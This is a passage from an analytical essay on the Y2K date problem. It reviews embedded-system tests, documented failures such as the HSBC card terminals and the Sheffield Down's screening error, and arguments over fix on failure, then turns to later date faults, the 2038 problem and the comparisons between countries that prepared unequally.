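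Plants that ran day and night had few chances to run these tests. A paper mill might stop for only a few days around Christmas, and a power station or oil platform might stop for maintenance once every two years. An operator who was not ready to test during a stop in early 1998 might not have another before 2000. Telephone companies could not take their networks down at all, so they built special laboratories for the tests, as Koskinen explained at a public meeting of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Briefing on Y2K* (1999). The work itself could be quick. The control system on Shell's Draugen oil platform had seven controllers and about 9,000 inputs and outputs, and the whole job took nine person-weeks, including two for the tests.

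Ragaller admitted that passing every step was no guarantee. He thought the safest course for some owners might be to switch a plant off before midnight and start it again in the new year, but in several tests systems had also failed to restart.

### What the early tests found

In mid-1997 Chrysler stopped its Sterling Heights assembly plant and set the clocks to 31 December 1999. The company's chairman, Robert Eaton, said that the security system would not let anyone in or out, and that Chrysler could not have paid its workers because the time clocks had failed. Thomas takes this account from a 1999 advisory by the International Y2K Cooperation Center. Eaton did not mention any trouble with the machines that build the cars, but the security failure alone would have disrupted production.

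Engineers at the Millennium Dome in London ran a similar test. The head of the Dome's Y2K project told Thomas that when they ran the clock from 23:55 past midnight, errors scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them. This is a poor measure of how many faults there were, since a single fault can produce a long series of error messages.

The food company Kraft checked 832 programmable logic controllers and found that 83, about 10 per cent, used dates in some way. According to the Center's advisory, 4 per cent of those 83, or about three controllers, had problems with dates in 2000. The faults were in a subtraction routine, and some involved the leap day. Kraft nevertheless classed every controller as critical, because if one failed, the company would have to stop that process and destroy any food that it could not be sure was properly cooked.

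Testing a shop's card terminal did not require changing a clock, because the card carried the future date. Visa estimated that the tenth of terminals that failed amounted to 1.3 million outlets worldwide, about 40,000 of them in Britain. Terminals with the fault rejected valid cards.

The most alarming result, a reactor shutdown in Sweden, is also the hardest to confirm. Thomas, citing only a web page, reports that in mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, expecting no problems, and that the computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. At the American regulator's meeting in February 1999, Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield mentioned a report that the Swedes had turned their dates forward, but he said only that there had been "some results". The test therefore probably took place, but the shutdown is supported only by the web page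 Thomas cites. Merrifield also mentioned a test in Nova Scotia, where some conventional power stations had their clocks set to May 2000 and were running without any problems.

Thomas lists other serious faults that people found before 2000, without always saying how they found them. One fault, in the field equipment that activates Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles, would have made the system inoperable. Another was on BP Exploration's oil platforms. BP told Thomas's consultants that finding this error had justified its whole Y2K programme, but Thomas does not say what the error was.

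### Why the failure rates differed so much

Britain's Action 2000 published estimates for embedded systems in general in February 1998. They came from research in 1997 and were far higher than Kraft's:

| Source of figure | What it covers | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Action 2000 | Embedded systems of all kinds | About 5% |
| Action 2000 | Systems in manufacturing | About 15% |
| Action 2000 | More sophisticated embedded systems | 50–80% |
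| ABB Review | Components of industrial control systems | Under 10% |
| Visa | Card terminals | About 10% |
| Kraft | All controllers tested | About 0.4% |
| Kraft | Controllers that used dates | About 4% |

Much of the difference comes from what people counted. Kraft's three faulty controllers are 0.4 per cent of those it tested but 4 per cent of those that used dates. A survey that counted only equipment with a date function would therefore report a rate ten times as high for the same faults.

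Larger systems were also more likely to contain a fault. If each part has a 5 per cent chance of a fault, independently of the others, a system with *n* parts has at least one fault with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51 per cent for 14 parts and 80 per cent for 31. Action 2000's high figure for sophisticated systems could therefore arise from ordinary parts. The same calculation helps to reconcile Kraft's results with Chrysler's. Ragaller said that a modern control system often had several hundred connected products. At Kraft's rate of 0.4 per cent, a plant with 300 devices would still have about a two in three chance of at least one fault. These figures are only a rough guide, because devices of the same model tended to share faults, so the faults were not independent.

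The definition of failure also raised the rates. ABB tested its products against BSI's four rules and counted a product as non-compliant if it broke any of them. Ragaller pointed out that customers could often keep using such products without trouble, because the fault did not matter for the job. He thought that most faults in control systems were not severe, and that the danger came from a few serious ones that engineers had to find among the rest.

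Owners also could not safely assume that their equipment would behave like somebody else's. ABB's engineers found two seemingly identical electronic balances, only one of which had the fault. A control system had application software, an operating system, start-up software and a clock chip, and each had gone through several versions. According to IndustryWeek's *Far from the madding code*, equipment makers bought microprocessors from different suppliers depending on the price, and might not know what was inside a given machine. Owners rarely had the code.

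Action 2000 also estimated that the world had about 7 billion embedded systems in 1996. Five per cent of that would be 350 million faulty systems, but this estimate is reliable only if the researchers tested a representative sample. Thomas does not say how they chose their systems. If they started with the ones they suspected, as a sensible engineer would, the true rate was lower.

### Anderson's study of Cambridge University

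Testing a disconnected device cannot show whether a failure would matter, because that depends largely on what people can do when it happens. Anderson tried to work out whether failures would matter at Cambridge University, which has more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges. He thought them a fair sample of small and medium-sized organisations. The colleges work much like hotels, the medical departments treat patients, and the laboratories run particle accelerators and gas turbines.

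In July 1998 he told a seminar of the university's departments what he expected of the world outside. He gave four possibilities, which add up to 100 per cent:

- 5 per cent for serious national disruption, such as power cuts lasting more than 48 hours or a failure of the banks or of welfare payments.
- 15 per cent for lesser disruption, such as the failure of local utilities in some parts of the country.
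- 60 per cent for indirect disruption from business failures abroad, such as a shortage of memory chips or a fall in share prices.
- 20 per cent for no measurable damage to the economy.

Anderson meant the 5 per cent only as an order of magnitude, high enough to justify a contingency plan. Water companies were one reason for the 15 per cent. The local company was spending about 30 million pounds on Y2K, while a similar one in the north of England was spending about a hundredth of that, and he doubted that their systems differed so much. He considered his views fairly typical of engineers working on the problem.

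The seminar persuaded the departments to take the work seriously. Over the following months they listed their systems and identified the critical ones. They tested these directly or, where a test was impossible or risky, asked the supplier. The answers came back in early 1999. Most systems were fine, and Anderson sorted the rest into five categories:

1. Most of the faulty systems only needed somebody to reset the date by hand in January. They were mainly PCs, with a few instruments such as pH meters.
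2. Some would go wrong in ways that did not matter to their users. A 24-hour heart recorder would put the wrong date on its tape, but doctors normally interpret the tape at once and file only their report.
3. A few were instruments that researchers had built for themselves, and a late repair would inconvenience nobody else.
4. Some depended on the suppliers' software corrections, including all the affected major equipment, such as NMR scanners.
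5. The university replaced the remaining systems because no correction existed. The most expensive were scintillation counters, which measure radioactivity. There were also two door-entry systems and three burglar alarms.

Anderson found nothing among the replaced equipment that would have caused a catastrophe if it had gone unnoticed until the new year. If an electronic door system failed, for example, staff could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour and hand out keys.

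The one real worry was the central accounting system, through which departments paid their suppliers. The university had planned to replace it, but the project ran late, so programmers patched the old system instead. Several departments had expected the new system to make their own unnecessary, so the delay left them with faulty systems. A department could still run two copies of its old system, one for orders up to mid-December 1999 and another for orders from January. It could also go back to paper, since Anderson's laboratory wrote only 200 to 300 cheques a month.

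He concluded that the university would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing. He thought most of the effort had been wasted and that the average small business owner who ignored Y2K was "acting quite rationally". His argument, published in December 1999, is one of the best for fix on failure. Unlike most people on either side, he had looked at the equipment.

His evidence supports a small organisation leaving most of the work to its suppliers, but it does not quite support doing nothing. The scanners were safe because their manufacturers had corrected the software, and he set them aside for that reason. If the manufacturers had also waited for failures, all their customers would have needed the corrections in the same week. Cambridge was also unusually well placed to cope with a bad January, because it could suspend its work in a way that a hospital cannot. Anderson had told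 the seminar that the university could send its students home and teach them later in the year, as it had done during the plague.

Later in the paper he listed his remaining worries. He had heard rumours that at least one British clearing bank was deceiving itself about its readiness, and he would not have been surprised if a large company had collapsed. He expected some major industrial accidents, most likely in countries with weak safety regulation. He now thought the main direct risk in Britain was panic. One medical practice, with more than 40 patients who would die without insulin, had begun to raise prescriptions for its vulnerable patients from 30 days' supply to 90. If every practice had done the same, the country would quickly have run out of medicines. By December this had not happened.

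Anderson feared that officials might panic too and activate an emergency scheme for cutting off ordinary telephone lines, which could itself frighten the public and cause utilities to fail. But his overall estimate of the danger had fallen a lot. In 1996, partly because of Y2K, he had bought a secluded country house with a wood-fired stove and a well. By the time he wrote the paper, the well had broken and he was not sure he would bother to repair it.

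### The test at a nuclear station

In June 1998 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1998) named the equipment in nuclear plants most likely to have the Y2K fault: security computers, radiation monitors, and the computers that log data, raise alarms and display the plant's safety status.

In February 1999, engineers at an American nuclear plant simulated the turn of the century to check a computer they had modified to remove the date fault. The computer failed and disabled the safety parameter display, which shows operators the condition of the reactor, for five hours. Shirley Jackson, who chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, described the incident at its meeting that week without naming the plant, which was probably Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

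Jackson stressed that the operators still had their alarm panels, that the failure had not reached any active safety system, and that the plant had stayed on line. Because the reactor happened to be running, this was one of the few tests that measured a consequence. She did not say whether a faulty repair or the test itself had caused the failure, but it came after the repair, and no inspection of the code had prevented it. She concluded that plants should repair and test early so that several failures did not occur together.

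Other evidence also suggested that the fault threatened displays and records more than the systems that shut a reactor down. In January 1999 the North American Electricity Reliability Council stated that no nuclear plant had found a Y2K problem that would have prevented a safe shutdown (Europhysics News, 1999). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999) reached a similar result in on-site audits of 12 operators with different types of reactor. By July the operators of all 103 American reactors had reported that their safety systems were free of the problem, according to the Commission's *Nuclear Power Plants Report Safety Systems Are Y2K Ready* (1999). Thirty-five reactors still needed other work, about a third of them on systems needed to generate power. GAO noted that one of Peach Bottom's reactors was among the last two with repairs to finish in October, though its safety systems were ready.

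The operators supplied most of this information themselves. Paul Gunter of the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a campaign group, complained to the Commission that it claimed to have no legal basis for requiring tests, and he asked how the public could be sure without independent ones. Jim Davis, the industry's representative, had said earlier that 62 of the 66 sites had undergone some kind of audit, many by experts from other companies. An audit of a programme is weaker evidence than a test of the equipment, however. Newer plants had more to test. In April 1999 Tokyo Electric ran a simulation at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on the first reactor in Japan to rely entirely on digital systems for control and safety.

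### Why most results stayed private

Companies ran far more tests than they described in public. Anderson complained that many organisations had spent a fortune on Y2K and refused to share what they found. When Cambridge wrote to its suppliers, the replies seemed to him to have come from lawyers who wanted to promise nothing. The university had experts who could take embedded systems apart, but they investigated none, because the suppliers had corrected the expensive equipment and nobody cared enough about the rest. Ragaller likewise found the information from smaller suppliers poor and often unreliable, and recommended talking directly to their engineers.

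Davis told the Commission that in 1997 engineers at other plants and at suppliers would tell him anything he asked. In 1998 they stopped sharing information for fear of lawsuits, and they started again after the disclosure Act. The Act had also brought more companies into the surveys of readiness, but Koskinen said at the same meeting that he was disappointed they were still slow to share technical details, such as which products had failed and how to test them.

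The nuclear industry was better than most at sharing test results. Its project managers exchanged them through a private mailing list and a workshop, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission put its audit reports on the web. Koskinen's policy of openness also covered tests, and he wanted companies to publish even the bad results.

The test results that became public probably overrepresent failures. A test that locked a car factory was more newsworthy than one in which a Nova Scotia power station kept working, and Anderson noticed that journalists who had given his warnings "massive coverage" in 1997 and 1998 found his later reassurance boring. Kraft's figures are useful mainly because they include the roughly 829 controllers in which the company found nothing wrong.

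## Failures recorded before, on and after 1 January 2000

Published tests probably exaggerated the danger, but records of real failures understate it. A company that found a wrong date on its invoices could usually correct it quickly and had no reason to tell anybody. By the end of February 2000 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem knew of hundreds of incidents. It had not been able to verify each one, and it thought the full extent would probably never be known. Counting failures is therefore not much use, but a few cases are documented well enough to show when the fault appeared, how much harm it did and how long the repair took.

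### The card machines of 28 December 1999

When British shops reopened on 28 December 1999 after a four-day Christmas break, 20,000 card terminals made by Racal refused valid cards. The bank HSBC had supplied 14,000 of them, and other banks the rest. An HSBC spokesman explained the fault in The Irish Times' *UK retailers hit by Y2K bug while airlines are upbeat*. The software looked four working days ahead, and on 28 December it reached 1 January 2000 for the first time. It read that date as 1 January 1900, which put the end of the four-day period before its start, and stopped.

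The fault would also disappear by itself on 1 January, when the terminal would compare that day with 5 January. Both dates fell in the same year, so the terminal would put them in the right order even if it had the century wrong.

Shops had to telephone for authorisation while queues grew, according to CBS News' *Y2K Credit Card Bug Hits UK*. Thomas quotes a report in which retailers claimed to have lost 5 million dollars in sales by the Wednesday. According to The Caterer's *Millennium bug strikes early* (1999), HSBC said that a shop only had to press a series of keys to fix the fault. According to a statement copied to the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list, the fault affected about 5 per cent of terminals, and the instructions had not reached every retailer at once. Because the repair was trivial, most of the harm seems to have come from that delay.

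The banks had installed the new terminals in the summer of 1999, when everybody in the card business knew about Y2K, and Racal said it did not know how its checks had missed the fault. The terminals failed only in the last four days of 1999, so the usual test of setting the clock forward may have missed it. An engineer who set the clock to 23:55 on 31 December and tried a card after midnight would have seen the terminal work perfectly.

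### The satellite ground station

A repair caused the most serious American failure on the night. At 7 p.m. in Washington on 31 December, midnight Greenwich Mean Time, a computer broke down at a ground station of the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites. Many military systems keep Greenwich time (Myers 2000, *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails*). The satellites kept working and the military kept control of them, but the station could not process their data.

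John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, described the repair in the *DoD News Briefing* (2000) of 4 January. He first heard of the problem at a quarter to eleven, and a backup procedure was working by a quarter to midnight. Officials generally said the gap lasted two or three hours, but Hamre's timetable would allow for nearly five. The backup started at about half of normal capacity and reached about 90 per cent by the end. Normal service returned on the afternoon of Sunday 2 January.

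The programmers had found the date fault and written a correction. They had tested each section successfully, but never the whole, because that would have meant stopping a system that ran day and night. At midnight two of the sections proved incompatible. In the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) of 13 January, Pentagon spokesman Kenneth Bacon compared the system to a patient's artificial lung, which nobody can switch off to test a new part. A reporter asked why the Pentagon had not planned a short stop at a time of its own choosing, if other systems could cover for this one. Bacon replied that they had expected the correction to work and preferred to keep the system running.

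It is hard to say how much the failure mattered. Hamre called it a significant event with "insignificant consequences", and Bacon conceded that some data was lost for good. Bacon denied a Chicago Tribune report that American photographic satellites had been all but blinded for nearly three days, according to Deseret News' *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch*. Outsiders could not check either version because the details were secret. Hamre also said that the quick recovery had cost money, because the right specialists were on duty that night with a backup ready. The department had prepared its other systems in the same way, and he counted this readiness as part of what the programme had bought.

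Other repairs did damage too. The Senate committee lists a Milwaukee telephone company whose Y2K update put so many errors into its directory's government listings that it agreed to reprint them. In Manatee County, Florida, changes meant as Y2K repairs delayed correct utility bills to 20,000 customers by a month. Thomas mentions a much worse case, an Australian utility that replaced its system and then could not issue accurate bills, collect direct debits or monitor its finances. It ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it. He blames hasty or incompetent work on replacement systems in general, so Y2K was perhaps only part of the cause.

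These cases count against the repairs in any comparison with fix on failure, and they complicate the argument about the quiet night. An organisation that left a harmless fault alone did not risk breaking the system by trying to correct it.

### The Down's syndrome tests in Sheffield

The card machines and the ground station stopped working, so people noticed within hours. PathLAN, a program at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, kept running but produced wrong results for nearly five months. Chozos's University of Glasgow thesis, *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, reconstructs what happened from the official inquiry report published by Ferres and colleagues in 2001.

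The hospital's immunology department had written the software in 1988 to estimate the risk that a pregnant woman's baby would have Down's syndrome. The software started with the risk for a woman of her age at delivery and adjusted it by a ratio based on her blood tests. Clinics then offered a further test, amniocentesis, to women whose risk was above a cut-off. Most centres set the cut-off between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, because amniocentesis causes a miscarriage in about 1 case in 200.

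An error in the age therefore changes the calculated risk. The risk for a woman of 40 is about 1 in 100. If her blood tests double it, the result is 1 in 50, and the clinic offers her amniocentesis. If the program uses the risk for a woman of 20, about 1 in 1,500, the same blood tests give 1 in 750, and the clinic reassures her. Both results look normal on a report. The hospital's acting chief executive confirmed in The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* that the error was in the age.

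In mid-January a senior nurse at another hospital noticed that too few high-risk results were coming back, and she telephoned the laboratory at least three times that month. She also reported that the program had rated an older woman low-risk, although the clinics treated all women over 35 as high-risk. This time the laboratory officer asked the colleague who had tested the program for Y2K, who said he had done the tests properly. The inquiry went no further, and the officer did not enter the case in the book kept beside the telephone for odd results.

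A midwife at a third hospital had the same suspicion in the spring. She telephoned twice and reached the same officer, who did not connect the two complaints. On 17 May she spoke to the head of the department and then decided to put her concerns in writing. He discovered that an audit requested in April had never been done, and ordered it for the next day. The result was placed on his desk, but his wife was about to give birth and he did not realise what the paper was.

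Also on 17 May, antenatal staff at the Northern General asked the laboratory to correct two women's dates of birth. The officer made the changes and noticed that the calculated risks stayed the same. The department left a message for one of the program's original developers, who had since moved away. On 23 May a colleague read the audit and found that every hospital had too few high-risk results. The developer logged on the next morning and found and corrected the fault in 37 minutes.

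Staff then spent about 12 hours searching the records for women with wrong results. Chozos gives the final number as 158, while newspapers first reported 154 and later 150. According to Chozos, two of the women had late abortions and two gave birth to children with Down's syndrome. The Independent's article on the inquiry's findings, *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, gives two abortions and four births. Chozos worked directly from the inquiry report. His figures total four affected pregnancies, which the newspaper may have mistaken for four births.

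Thomas's version, in which a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome, can hardly be right. The women had their blood tests at around 15 to 18 weeks, so even those tested in early January were not due until June, after the laboratory had found the fault.

The Independent says that about 4,000 women at nine hospitals were tested between 4 January and 24 May, or about 200 a week. About eight of those 200 received a wrong result, which is fewer than one a week at each hospital on average. A nurse at one hospital could therefore suspect that something was wrong but could not easily prove it. The laboratory saw the results from all nine hospitals and could have proved it, but its staff attributed the odd figures to a different mix of women. The inquiry blamed overconfidence arising from the service's earlier success. Chozos adds that the staff also had great confidence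 in their Y2K work, so the test that was meant to find the fault made them less likely to suspect it.

Fix on failure depends on somebody noticing the failure. That was no problem with the card machines, but in Sheffield it took 20 weeks to notice a fault that took 37 minutes to repair. By then the women had lost part of the time in which they could have had further tests and made a decision. Other faults of this kind may never have been noticed. Somebody did notice one on the Senate committee's list, in a bone-density machine at a Japanese university that miscalculated patients' ages.

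### Quiggin's argument from the failures of 1999

The Australian economist John Quiggin (2004) argued in *The Y2K scare* that people could have foreseen how little would go wrong on 1 January 2000, because many date faults were due to appear earlier. The research firm Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, 10 per cent on 1 January 2000 and 55 per cent later in 2000, which implies roughly twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Many organisations, some of them badly prepared, had entered their 2000 financial year during 1999, and nobody had reported a critical system failure. Doubling that count still gave zero as the best estimate for critical failures in 2000, even without further repairs. Quiggin concluded that most organisations should have switched to fix on failure.

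This is a good argument because it uses evidence that was available before 1 January 2000. It also exposes a weakness in the official case. Gartner promoted concern about Y2K and sold advice on it, and officials who accepted its timetable should have asked what it meant that 1999 had few failures.

However, the estimate of zero is less certain than it looks. If critical failures happen independently and three are expected in 1999, there is still a 5 per cent chance (e⁻³) of seeing none. A year without critical failures is therefore consistent with up to about three expected failures in 1999 and, by Gartner's ratio, five or six in 2000. This would rule out a general collapse but not a failed power grid or bank.

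The failures of 1999 occurred in programs that look ahead, such as budgets, forecasts and expiry checks. A controller that only reads the current date cannot fail until its clock passes midnight, and Gartner's own chart showed a separate spike for embedded systems at the rollover. Quiggin, however, thought embedded systems could hardly depend on the right date, because changing a battery would then reset the clock and make the equipment fail at once. That is true of much equipment, but the locked doors at Chrysler's plant show that some equipment did depend on the date. The Senate committee says that tests in the last quarter of 1999 reduced the expected failure rate of embedded chips from 2 or 3 per cent to 0.001 per cent. This supports Quiggin's conclusion, but the evidence came too late for anyone planning in 1998.

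He also took the lack of reports about earlier leap years as a sign that date errors did little harm. Thomas quotes a counterexample from an aluminium plant, where the control system subtracted the day of the year from 366. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the answer was 0, and the program accepted only positive numbers. The whole system shut down, which damaged equipment and caused a long delay in production. Engineers at a sister plant heard in time and switched to manual control. The account is confused about where the first plant was, but if it is broadly right, date faults could do serious damage without becoming widely known.

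The biggest complication in Quiggin's comparison is that most large organisations had already corrected many of their systems in both years. American agencies reported 92 per cent of their critical systems ready by March 1999. Repairs reduced the failures in both years, so the low number of failures in 1999 cannot show how unrepaired systems would have performed. It suggests that few faults remained only if organisations had repaired the systems due to fail in 2000 as thoroughly as those due to fail in 1999. But sensible managers repaired the most urgent systems first, so in the middle of 1999 the systems that would not fail until January were probably less finished.

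Quiggin's conclusion is thus strongest for the repairs remaining in late 1999. He claimed that the evidence was sufficient early in the year, but Australia's 2000 financial year, for instance, began only in July, when organisations had already spent most of the money. He needs other evidence to show that the earlier spending was wasted, and he relies on countries that did very little and had few problems.

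### What the surveys of large firms found

Quiggin's claim concerned critical systems, and smaller failures were in fact common before 2000. The consultancy Cap Gemini America regularly surveyed computing managers at large American companies. A report by the U.S. Senate gives the first two results, and ESJ's *62% of Major Firms Doubt Full Year 2000 Compliance* (1999) the last three:

| Survey | Large firms that had already had a Y2K failure |
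|---|---|
| December 1997 | 7% |
| March 1998 | 37% |
| December 1998 | 55% |
| Spring 1999 | 72% |
| Summer 1999 | 75% |

Cap Gemini's last survey covered 144 companies, according to IndustryWeek's *Survey finds firms unprepared for Y2K*. Financial miscalculation or loss was the most frequent failure, at 92 per cent, followed by processing disruptions at 84 per cent. But ESJ's *The Y2K Bug Has Already Struck En Masse* (1999) puts business disruption at only 2 per cent, which would be two or three firms. Cap Gemini sold Y2K services and had a reason to make the problem look large, so the low figure for serious trouble is more convincing.

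Computerworld's *Y2K glitches rise* describes a typical case. A partner of the retailer Sears put faulty code into a system that both companies used to exchange data, and Sears could not schedule orders with the manufacturer for a few days. The public heard about very few of these failures. The President's Council cited the figure of over 70 per cent in its final report to explain why so little news came from small businesses in January. Firms had already shown before the rollover that they could have failures and repair them without telling the public.

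Both sides can use these surveys. They show that the fault was widespread and that failures occurred without making the news. They also show that firms could repair most failures afterwards without much harm, which supports the case for fix on failure. But conditions were unusually good, because the failures were spread over two years and the firms already had Y2K teams who knew the code. In *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999), the U.S. Department of Commerce counted on "literally millions of technicians" around the world to deal with problems as they occurred. If everyone had chosen fix on failure from the beginning, there would have been fewer such technicians and more failures at once.

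There is no sign of the large wave of problems that Gartner predicted would follow the rollover. Gartner had expected problems to peak in the middle of 2000 and linger into 2003. Quiggin notes that a commentator who adjusted its estimates after the rollover thought that only 5 per cent of problems had yet appeared. Within months, officials closed programmes that had been planned to last for years. At least one serious fault, in PathLAN, was still running unnoticed in the spring of 2000.

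### Date faults between 2000 and 2022

On the morning of 31 December 2000, 29 of the Norwegian state railway's newest trains would not start. Their onboard computers did not accept the date, and the manufacturer, Adtranz, admitted that nobody had thought to test it. Engineers set the clocks back to 1 December, which got the trains running and gave them a month to find the cause. Hamre had warned in January that programs that number the days of the year might fail on that date because they would have to count to 366. It is uncertain whether the trains had this fault, but ABB had included the date in a test list it published in 1998.

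Setting back the clock was a common temporary repair. The Senate committee believed that most repairs outside the United States were of this kind and would later have to be replaced with permanent ones. It also expected trouble when windowed programs, which infer the century from a cut-off year, reached their cut-offs.

Many programmers had chosen 2020 as the cutoff. Splunk, a program that companies use to search their computer records, recognised two-digit years only up to 19. Copies without the correction its maker issued in late 2019 could not read such dates properly from 1 January 2020. On the same day, parking meters in New York stopped accepting cards, and workers had to visit about 14,000 of them. The meters' payment software had reached an end date that nobody had extended, so the cause was a neglected setting rather than a Y2K window. The two are easy to confuse, and nobody knows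 how many of that month's failures came from windowing.

Newer programs had date faults of their own. In January 2010 up to 20 million German bank cards became unusable, a far larger payment failure than that of HSBC's terminals. The usual cause of that year's faults was confusion between two ways of storing numbers, so that one program wrote the year as 10 and another read it as 16. On 1 January 2022 the 2016 and 2019 versions of Microsoft's Exchange server stopped delivering email. A component stored the date and time as a single number starting with the two-digit year, a practice that Y2K should have taught programmers to treat with care. One minute past midnight became 2,201,010,001, which was more than the field's maximum of 2,147,483,647.

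### The Year 2038 problem

The same limit causes the next large dated hazard. Many systems descended from the Unix operating system store time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. If they store that number in 32 bits, with one bit for the sign, it reaches its maximum of 2,147,483,647 at 03:14:07 Greenwich time on 19 January 2038. One second later it becomes a large negative number, and the system reads the date as 13 December 1901.

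As with Y2K, the 2038 problem first affects programs that calculate future dates. In May 2006 the web server AOLserver began to crash because some administrators had set a timeout of a billion seconds, nearly 32 years, to mean "never". Adding this to the current time gave a date in 2038 that was too late for 32-bit Unix time to represent.

The permanent repair is to store time in 64 bits, which lasts for about 292 billion years. Most modern computers already do so. Older and cheaper 32-bit devices are harder to repair because, as with date expansion, every program that exchanges times must agree on the new length. The core of the operating system Linux has supported the change on 32-bit machines since 2020. Debian, one of the main versions of Linux, adopted it in August 2025 for nearly all its 32-bit systems, but not for old PCs, where it would have stopped existing programs from working.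 In 2025 a standard type of time field in the popular database MySQL still ran only to January 2038.

The Senate committee expected no pervasive problems in 2038, because the fault came from the limits of particular software and people would remember Y2K. The software has since spread to many routers, industrial controllers and other embedded systems. Programmers can correct Linux, but this doesn't fix a device whose owner never installs the new version or whose maker has gone out of business. At the end of 2026, 11 years remain, and some industrial equipment stays in use longer than that.

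An attacker may be able to trigger the 2038 failure early, because computers usually take the time from a network or from satellite signals, and both can be forged. In 2016 Aanchal Malhotra and colleagues at Boston University showed how attackers could change the time on computers that used the internet's standard time service without authentication. The service normally rejects a sudden change of more than about 16 minutes, which would rule out a jump to 2038. But many computers accept a larger change when they start up, so an attacker could wait for a restart or cause one.

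In September 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned of a related weakness in a console that monitors fuel tanks. An attacker who set its clock past the 2038 limit might interfere with logins and disable the console. The security researchers Pedro Umbelino and Trey Darley argued that year that owners should treat the 2038 fault as a vulnerability that attackers can already use. They have shown that this is possible for some devices, but there is much less evidence on how many attackers can reach in practice. An attacker could trigger the fault on a vulnerable device at any time before 2038, so its owner cannot tell from the calendar how long remains to fix it.

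## Comparisons of countries and firms that prepared unequally

The lack of failures in 1999 could not show that earlier spending had been wasted, because it came after the money was spent. To make that case, Quiggin pointed to countries and firms that had repaired far less and had no more trouble on 1 January 2000. This is the sceptics' best argument, because the places that did little give some idea of what would have happened without the repairs. Even the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which defended the spending, wrote of the late starters that "no significant differences in outcomes are yet apparent".

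### The places that did little

Italy is Quiggin's main example. Observers generally thought it the least prepared of the developed countries. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head, Enrico Bettinelli, estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Italians repaired only their critical systems, and most Y2K campaigners thought even that work inadequate. In November 1999 Britain's Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the new year. Yet the reported failures were slight. Thomas mentions courthouse computers that got prisoners' dates wrong by a hundred years.

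Russia and its neighbours caused even more alarm. In September 1999 a Senate panel was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries, and partly did so. The date change caused no evident trouble in Eastern Europe. Quiggin mentions only one failure there, a Slovenian magazine that printed the wrong date.

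Anderson had noticed the same contrast well before the rollover, probably in 1997. British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending hundreds of millions of pounds, while similar companies in South Korea and the Czech Republic were doing nothing. Because the companies used similar equipment, he reasoned that "they could not both be right", and that either consultants were swindling British industry or several countries were heading for severe disruption. South Korea did have some failures, but they fell short of the severe disruption he had considered possible. About 900 families lost their heating for most of a day, and a court summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900.

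Some organisations in the United States were also unprepared. By 1 September 1999 only 28 per cent of American schools had their critical systems ready, and a government report warned of failures in payrolls and student records, but few of these failures occurred. An estimated 1.5 million small American firms did no Y2K work at all. On 3 January 2000, the first working day of the year, the US Small Business Administration received around 40 calls about computer trouble, roughly its usual number.

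Anderson's two English water companies are the most closely matched pair. They ran similar businesses under the same laws, but one was spending 30 million pounds to prepare for Y2K and the other about 300,000. Thomas's long list of failures includes no English water company.

### What the comparison assumes

Quiggin's argument relies on what economists call a natural experiment, though he does not use the term. In a natural experiment, circumstances rather than a researcher determine who receives a treatment. Here the treatment is remediation, and its benefit is the number of failures among the unprepared minus the number among the prepared. Both groups had few serious failures, so the benefit seems close to zero.

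The inference depends on three assumptions:

- The two groups had similar systems, so the unprepared show what the prepared would have suffered without repairs.
- Their outcomes were independent, meaning that one organisation's repairs did not protect another.
- The figures on who prepared are correct.

The systems were probably not similar. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Y2K World Status Update* (1999) reported in June that the richest countries, the largest companies, and the financial and most regulated industries had made the most progress. They generally also had the most to lose. Suppose that a large bank has a 30 per cent chance of a crippling failure without repairs and a 1 per cent chance with them, while a corner shop has a 1 per cent chance without any. If the bank repairs its systems and the shop does nothing, both face a 1 per cent risk. Comparing the two would suggest that repairs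 are useless, although they cut the bank's risk by 29 percentage points.

Quiggin thinks the differences in preparation between countries had little to do with the danger. Newspapers in English-speaking countries copied one another's warnings, and managers there feared that a jury would punish them for ignoring a known risk. Italian managers had less reason to fear a lawsuit. If preparation depended on language and law, comparing the countries' results is much fairer, because neither affects how many faults a computer has.

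But some of the biggest spenders do not fit this explanation. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem noted that, according to some analysts, Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States. The Cooperation Center's figures put Sweden well above the United States. These three European countries are not English-speaking and do not have American-style litigation, but all were rich and had many computers.

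The water companies avoid most of this difficulty because they shared a language, courts and a line of business. But they are only one pair, and Anderson described them in July 1998, when the lower-spending company still had nearly 18 months to spend more. Some of the 30 million pounds may also have bought new systems that the other company would have charged to a different budget. Anderson named neither company, so the comparison is hard to check.

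### How much Italy spent

The figures on who prepared are weak as well. In February 1999 the Senate committee complained that it was "very difficult to get acceptable assessments from foreign countries". Much of the evidence of Italian neglect came from campaigners such as Taskforce 2000, which told travellers to avoid Germany too. Quiggin believes that campaigners exaggerated the danger. If so, they may also have exaggerated Italy's neglect. Bettinelli's figure of 15 per cent measured what the public knew, and a bank can repair its programs without the public knowing.

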